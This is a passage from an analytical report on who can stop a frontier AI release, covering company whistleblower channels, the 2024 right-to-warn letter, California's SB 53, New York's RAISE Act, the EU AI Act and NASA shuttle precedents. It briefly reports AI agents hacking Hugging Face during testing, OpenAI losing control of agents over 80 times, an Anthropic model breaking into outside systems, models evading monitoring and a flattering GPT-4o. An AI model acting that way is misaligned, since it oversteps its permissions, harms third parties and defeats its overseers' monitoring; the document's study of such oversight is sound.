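- Protection from retaliation. The tester needs to know that the company won't punish an honest report, even one that turns out to be wrong.
- Clear rules on outside evaluators. The tester may want to ask a fraud expert whether the attack is realistic. If the rules are vague, a cautious tester won't ask and a bold one risks being fired.

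When a safety concern involves a model that is about to launch, it would be better to require an executive to answer it before anyone approves the release than to set a deadline counted from the date of the report. That kind of deadline suits a complaint about expenses, but a model could launch before it passes. The executive could still go ahead with the launch after replying, so a tester couldn't stop it just by filing complaints.

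### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. People who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Such an agreement could silence the people who are most likely to know about an overruled finding and who depend least on the company for a job.

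Sam Altman wrote on May 18 that the equity provision "embarrassed" him and that OpenAI would change it, TechRepublic reported. OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from theirs, except where the promise was mutual, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements and said it wouldn't enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

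On June 4, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and all four who still did signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

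1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no retaliation through people's earned financial benefits.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

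In its reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met part of the second principle, but it took concerns to the company rather than to an independent organisation.

The dispute over contracts continued in July, when whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower payments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. It isn't publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

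The letter's first principle has had the most success. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because someone has to judge whether the other processes have failed, and an employee who has just lost an argument may be too quick to conclude that they have. A premature disclosure could also help attackers, for example if it included a working jailbreak. But if employees have no right to disclose concerns publicly, a company that ignores its own channel can also keep the public from finding out. The signatories partly accepted the objection to public disclosure, and agreed that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

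### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a process that lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy, by name or anonymously. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

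These rules address a conflict of interest, since the RSO both approves releases and receives complaints about them. The chief executive also approves releases, but the policy doesn't require complaints about the chief executive to go to anyone on the board. The other executive on the list may well report to the chief executive.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, document the findings and protect reporters from retaliation. It must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, so directors could notice, for instance, that investigators had dismissed four complaints about the same launch. However, a report that investigators wrongly dismiss could take up to three months to reach a director, and the model might be on sale by then.

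Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Anyone offered an agreement with a non-disparagement clause must be free to disclose that the clause exists.

The channel's main limitation is its scope. AIWI noted that an earlier version covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revised version that added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route should help, since so much of the policy now depends on judgement.

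A release decision can be dangerous without breaching the developer's safety policy. Anthropic said its policy didn't require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. If the company had released the model to everyone, a tester who thought the release was reckless might have had no violation to report.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's channel covers much more. In its policy of January 12, OpenAI (2026) defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, inadequate safeguards, and gaps in red-teaming or launch processes. The Model Behavior team's worries about the flattering version of GPT-4o would have qualified as an AI Safety Concern.

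OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, because judging these concerns takes a lot of background knowledge. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or thinks a problem needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time. The team's Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports and lets the team ask the reporter questions.

Compliance then consults experts and works out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can leave the decision with them. Otherwise it can escalate to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

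OpenAI emphasizes that this process isn't a formal investigation. That is reasonable, because two people can disagree about a model's safety without either having done anything wrong, and Compliance isn't well placed to overrule experts. The drawback is that Compliance decides whether the SSC hears about the concern, and an employee who disagrees with that decision has no stated right to appeal or go directly to the committee.

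The deadlines in OpenAI's policy apply to misconduct reports. The company aims to acknowledge these within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the reporter when the review is over but sets no date. Whether the deadlines apply may therefore depend on how an employee describes the problem. Intentionally violating OpenAI's AI safety rules counts as misconduct, so the deadlines should cover an employee who alleges that a manager deliberately skipped a required test, but might not cover one who reports the same skipped test as an oversight.

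Under OpenAI's policy, employees may report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. This freedom doesn't cover reports to independent evaluators. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It doesn't explain how an employee gets permission to discuss a problem with an outside expert.

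In a post accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, citing the technology's implications for national security. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Staff in the European Union have somewhat more freedom. According to OpenAI's appendix for them, the law may protect a public disclosure if the company or an authority didn't act in time on an earlier report, or if the danger to the public is imminent. This protection is close to the fourth principle in the 2024 letter.

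### What SB 53 requires

A company's promise not to retaliate may not give employees a right they can enforce in court. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that US technology companies' contracts usually preserve management's freedom to dismiss employees. Federal law also has gaps, since the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation doesn't cover whistleblowers who report inside their company but not to the SEC.

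California filled part of this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

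The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows at least one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated California's transparency law for frontier AI, which is another part of SB 53.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

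The law probably covers a tester who finds that a model can help people make a biological weapon, but probably not one who finds that it encourages suicidal users, because that harm affects one person at a time. Jones's report about Copilot Designer wouldn't have met the definition either. The law also refers to employees, so it may not protect the outside experts who do much of the red-teaming.

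Developers can't prevent covered employees from disclosing this information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, and they can't retaliate against employees who do. The list doesn't include journalists or independent evaluators.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. According to Vensure, these are developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must give an employee who files a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

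A dismissed employee who sues must show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. The court can order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter colleagues from using their rights.

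The two companies' published policies and the law differ most on timing and on who hears a report:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI, for safety concerns | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The RSO, another executive, or a director if the RSO is the subject | Compliance | Authorities, or certain people inside the company |
| Response time | Prompt investigation | No date | Monthly updates from large developers |
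| When directors hear | Quarterly, or promptly for a substantiated material risk | If the concern is escalated to them | Quarterly, at large developers |
| Talking to outside evaluators | No rule in the scaling policy | Misconduct if unauthorised | Not protected |

In January 2026, AIWI called OpenAI's policy for raising concerns the most comprehensive that a frontier AI company had published. But it noted that OpenAI hadn't explicitly promised the monthly updates or quarterly reports that SB 53 requires, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but putting it in writing would help employees who are deciding whether to risk a report.

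### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

On October 9, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It added that its work requires a high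 degree of trust.

OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It didn't publish the details or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers had given their own account the day before, in a letter to the SSC, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They denied leaking information for a news article about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and argued that the article had damaged their work. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

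Each of the three also addressed their own case:

- Korbak was told orally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that he had tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation.
- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
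- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that board members and senior executives knew about the work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Later that month, it emerged that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide things, so the setting proves little by itself, but it makes it harder for either side to show what the messages contained.

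OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its confidentiality rules. Safety researchers know about unreleased models and security weaknesses, and even a well-intentioned leak could do harm. The researchers also have a strong point, since investigating an incident with an outside evaluator requires sharing sensitive information.

The accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. Both sides could be partly right, because a general ban on disclosing confidential information can be clear even if the rules for a new kind of investigation aren't. OpenAI could also have objected to how Korbak communicated with METR without objecting to the contact itself. The most useful evidence would be the written rules in force that summer, any permission the researchers had, and any surviving messages. The SSC could have an independent lawyer examine this evidence and publish the conclusion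 without the confidential details.

None of the three researchers describes being dismissed for filing a report through the Raising Concerns channel, so the case isn't a direct test of the channel. But it could affect whether others use it. The researchers wrote that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff no longer knew what conduct was allowed. Colleagues who believe OpenAI's account have less to fear than those who believe the researchers' account, but neither group has been told exactly which conduct to avoid.

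The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. Clear rules would also protect the company by making it easier to show that someone had broken them.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman on October 29 to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They requested answers by November 13.

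### Whether the channels work

There is little public evidence about how well AI companies' channels for raising concerns work. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others which found that people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation.

Internal reporters' share of retaliation cases doesn't establish that reporting internally is riskier than going outside, because most people who report a problem may do so internally. Suppose 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers report inside their companies and 50 go outside. If 92 of the internal reporters and 8 of the others suffer retaliation, internal reporters make up 92% of the cases. But only 9.7% of internal reporters suffer retaliation, compared with 16% of those who go outside. The research does show that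 internal reporting can be dangerous, so a channel needs real protection for the people who use it.

In its campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI says it has evidence that many employees don't know, understand or trust the policies that apply to them. A small number of reports could therefore mean either that a company has few problems or that its staff are afraid to mention them.

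The House Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, says two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. If this account is right, the warning reached senior people and they put the schedule first, which a good channel might have prevented.

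Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance could have taken no further action if it concluded that the appropriate people had already made the decision. It could instead have sent the warning to the SSC, whose members weren't responsible for the launch schedule. The policy allows both, so the outcome would have depended on the Compliance team's judgement.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This may provide better evidence, but it will leave out concerns that companies resolve internally. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, which could cover how it handled noncompliance reports.

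Companies could also test their channels directly. An outside reviewer could submit a realistic but invented report that a critical finding has gone missing before a launch, then record how many days the report takes to reach someone who can hold the release. The company would have to tell a few directors beforehand so that nobody delayed a real launch because of the test.

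## Laws that bear on the decision to release

An employee can report a dangerous release to California's attorney general, but the attorney general can act only if the company may have broken a law. A law can bear on a release decision by imposing any of these duties:

- Publication. The company must have a process for deciding on releases, and must publish it.
- Compliance. The company must follow the process it has published.
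- Release prohibition. The company must not release an unreasonably dangerous model, even if its own process would allow it.

Suppose a red team finds that a model gives novices useful help with a biological weapon, and the company's policy lets the chief executive accept that risk. If the chief executive accepts it and the company reports the finding honestly, the company has met its publication and compliance duties. Only a ban on release would give a government grounds to object.

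| Law | Publication | Compliance | Release prohibition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Replaced in March 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | Yes | No | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Mostly records for regulators | Must assess and reduce serious risks | No general ban, but the Commission can restrict a model | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

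### Two attempts to prohibit dangerous releases

According to its official digest, California's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from offering a covered model to the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". It would also have barred them from using such a model themselves, except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

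Much of the argument was about how sure a developer would have to be. Critics said companies would have to prove that no use of a model could end in catastrophe, and researchers at Caltech called such proof virtually impossible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill at the time required only "reasonable assurance" and explicitly did not require certainty. Legislators still replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" in the final amendment. Courts apply that standard in ordinary negligence cases, but they would have had to work out what it meant for a jailbreak that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

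New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model that, with no meaningful human involvement, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

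The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also have asked a judge for an injunction, which mattered more to a release decision because it might have kept a model off the market. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, so the judge could have seen much of the red team's evidence.

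Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed an amendment that repealed the release prohibition along with the rest of the original text. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or about March 19, so the prohibition may have been in effect for about eight days, though nobody seems to have enforced it.

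Hochul had a point about specificity, since a developer might not have learned what counted as an unreasonable risk until it was in court. Legislators removed the prohibition, but they could instead have defined the risk more closely, for example with a maximum failure rate and a required amount of testing.

### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places most of its duties on large developers, which must also give employees an anonymous reporting channel. A model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold isn't covered, however dangerous it is. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors, and review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

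SB 53 leaves the content of those rules to the developer. It doesn't set the thresholds or specify a test result that rules out release. By the time a new model comes out, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card.

If a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The compliance duty turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A rule requiring "sufficient" safeguards is harder to break, and harder to prove broken, than a rule against releasing a model that fails more than once in 1,000 attempts.

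The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, copies most of this. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, and the penalties section no longer mentions injunctions.

New York's RAISE Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers who owns the company and whom to contact, not whether the model is safe, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements later. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*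 (2026).

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All of these state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override such laws.

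### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. This must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Developers must also report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

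Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The power to restrict market access is the closest thing to a government veto in any of these laws. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission will usually act on models already in use.

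No government seems to have used any of these powers to stop a release. The Commission started by asking for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

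### Whether the cases of 2026 reach release decisions

The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. During testing, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations.

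The AI Act exempts research, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. The Act plainly covers release decisions, since releasing a model in the EU puts it on the market, but the first cases concern what companies did before release.

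California's lawsuit is also about testing. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of using a flawed environment to test models known to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them off during experiments and training.

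Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports the reply of OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

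Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer misled by a safety promise.

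The suit doesn't challenge OpenAI's decision to release any particular model, but it could affect releases indirectly, because a company ordered to test more securely might need longer before each launch. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. A prosecutor could make the same argument against a company that released a model in breach of a published rule.

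### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules that go well beyond present laws, though he opposes a general pause. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

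David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. Rules that a rich company can easily afford to follow may well keep out smaller rivals, so the plan's details, such as who would count as a frontier developer, should address the objection. But a power to block training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic.

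### A developer ignores its own rule

Suppose a California developer has published a rule that it won't release a model if more than 1 in 1,000 attacks on the model's biological-weapons safeguards succeed. In February 2027, its red team succeeds in 12 of 3,000 attempts. The chief executive releases the model anyway on March 1, in the United States and Europe. The model and the company are both large enough for the state laws to apply.

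| Who could act | Basis | What they could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | Their authority over the company | Have the model withdrawn | Within days, if someone tells them |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Probably months |
| California's attorney general | Unfair competition law | Ask a court to order a change | Probably months, or sooner with a temporary order |
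| New York's attorney general | RAISE Act | Sue for up to $1 million for a first violation | Probably months |
| European Commission | AI Act | Evaluate or restrict the model, and fine the company | Probably months |

If the company reports the test honestly in its system card, anyone can compare the result on launch day with the rule. If it leaves the result out, the attorneys general may have a second violation, for a misleading statement, but someone first has to tell them about it. Employees who tell them have some legal protection. Users can't sue under either state law, although people harmed by the model might later bring an ordinary negligence claim.

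In the OpenAI case, Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. At that pace, a suit over the March 1 release would come on June 27. The company might have replaced the model by then, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

The state fines probably wouldn't change the chief executive's mind. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, a $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual sales is a more serious deterrent, at $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. But the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its duties under the AI Act, and breaking a self-imposed limit might not be enough by itself.

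The company could also dispute which document binds it. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework around specific legal requirements, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond them. If a developer with two such documents put its stop-ship rule only in the broader one, it could claim that the rule was never part of its legal framework. An attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever their title.

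An easier way to avoid a violation would be to change the rule before breaking it. Both state laws give a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. The company could raise its limit to five in 1,000 on February 27, release the model on March 1, and publish the change and its justification as late as March 29. An attorney general might argue that the company still had to follow the published version in the meantime, but neither law clearly settles the point. Legislators could prevent this by providing that a weaker rule takes effect only once the developer has published it, and doesn't apply to a model that has already failed the old one.

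## Arguments for and against a safety veto

A safety veto would let a body inside the company block a launch. This body wouldn't be responsible for the release schedule, and the chief executive alone couldn't override it, though the board of directors might still be able to. If the developer broke its own release rule, the body could act before the launch, while a government would probably take months to respond.

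OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so it has less power than a veto would give it. The company's directors can reverse a decision, but only if they hear about it in time. Joint approval, as at Anthropic, is a veto in the sense used here only if the second signer has no stake in the launch date and the chief executive can't replace them.

The argument for a veto has four premises:

1. People who are responsible for a schedule underestimate risk.
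2. Independent safety staff are better judges of severe findings.
3. Releasing a product wrongly costs more than delaying it wrongly.
4. Staff wouldn't report less because of the veto.

If all four are true, a company with a veto should make fewer disastrous mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from NASA, where two shuttle accidents led investigators to ask who should be able to stop a launch.

### Do schedule owners underestimate risk?

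After the Challenger accident, Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. The chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million under the managers' estimate and about 39% under the engineers' estimate.

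The managers were badly wrong, but the schedule may not have been the reason. Feynman couldn't tell whether they believed their figure or produced it for outsiders. Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, NASA's engineers at Marshall estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. The difference suggests that people may be optimistic about what they have to deliver, but it doesn't prove it.

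Feynman's account of the engines' turbine blades is better evidence. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice that time without failing. When blades began to crack, NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds at full power, the time one set had run when inspectors found cracks in it. This removed the safety factor of two. Officials then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke, which made cracking a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem. Feynman noted that keeping the limit high mattered to NASA because Challenger was about to fly with an engine very close to it.

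### When the estimate decides the launch

A simple rule is to stop a launch if *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of disaster, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *C* is the cost of a delay long enough to remove the danger. Assume that losing a shuttle and its crew costs $10 billion and the delay costs $10 million. Neither figure comes from NASA.

| Who estimates | Probability | Expected loss | Decision |
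|---|---|---|---|
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | $100 million | Delay |
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | Launch |

The engineers and managers would reach opposite decisions about any delay costing between $100,000 and $100 million, even if they agreed on how much the crew's lives and the schedule were worth. Whoever estimates the probability therefore largely makes the decision, which is a good reason not to leave the estimate to the person responsible for the launch date.

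The rule also shows when a wrongful release is worse than a wrongful delay. Suppose delaying an AI model costs $200 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The company should wait if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 500. But if the worst plausible outcome is $50 million in harm, the delay isn't worth it even if the harm is certain. A veto over every finding would be hard to justify, because for many ordinary findings a wrongful release is not worse than a wrongful delay, as it is for catastrophic ones.

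A company may also count only its own losses. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion but the company would be bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its own break-even risk is 1 in 100. At a risk of 1 in 200, it would gain by releasing a model that society would want it to hold back. A veto might solve this problem if its holders have a duty to count everyone's losses, but more accurate risk estimates wouldn't.

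### Safety staff and the loss of Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of foam insulation had hit its wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers then had to prove there was a danger without the images they needed.

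The safety staff in the relevant meetings were largely silent, and engineers recognised the danger. This counts against the claim that safety staff are better judges. The investigators blamed the safety organisation's lack of independence and resources. The shuttle programme paid for most of its own safety oversight, a problem that government auditors had identified in 1990. It had also granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and more than a third of these had not been reviewed in ten years.

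The investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Warwick reported that one of them, Stephen Turcotte, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, have the sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

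The investigators also discussed an earlier proposal that was closer to a plain veto. In 2002, a task force had suggested that every launch require three "keys", held by NASA, its contractor and an independent safety office. The investigators didn't think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations.

The evidence for a safety veto includes organisations that already separated safety from the schedule. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force rockets checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. These comparisons are encouraging but not controlled, since the Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets. In the Navy's reactor programme, the technical experts responsible for the requirements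 had authority over safety, rather than a separate office that monitored them. An AI company that gave a veto to a compliance department would copy the Navy programme's independence but not its technical expertise.

### What NASA did with the recommendation

NASA first gave the authority to individual experts and paid them from a headquarters fund. SpaceRef reported that a group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight felt this met the investigators' intent. In 2006, NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments.

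That June, about 25 senior managers voted on whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. The two who voted no were Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer (Sun Journal). They worried that foam could come off small ramps on the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. According to Spaceflight Now, this would be the first shuttle flight with a system that NASA had formally placed in its "unacceptable risk" category.

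Griffin went ahead with the shuttle launch despite the objections. In *NASA Approves Shuttle Launch over objections*, Bille (2006) quotes him as saying that the dissenters were right to object within their own disciplines, "but there are larger considerations". One of these was finishing the International Space Station. Griffin also thought that even if foam hit the shuttle, the crew would reach orbit safely and could then repair the damage or wait at the station.

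Discovery's safe return is weak evidence that Griffin was right, because a flight with a 10% chance of disaster would still return safely nine times in ten.

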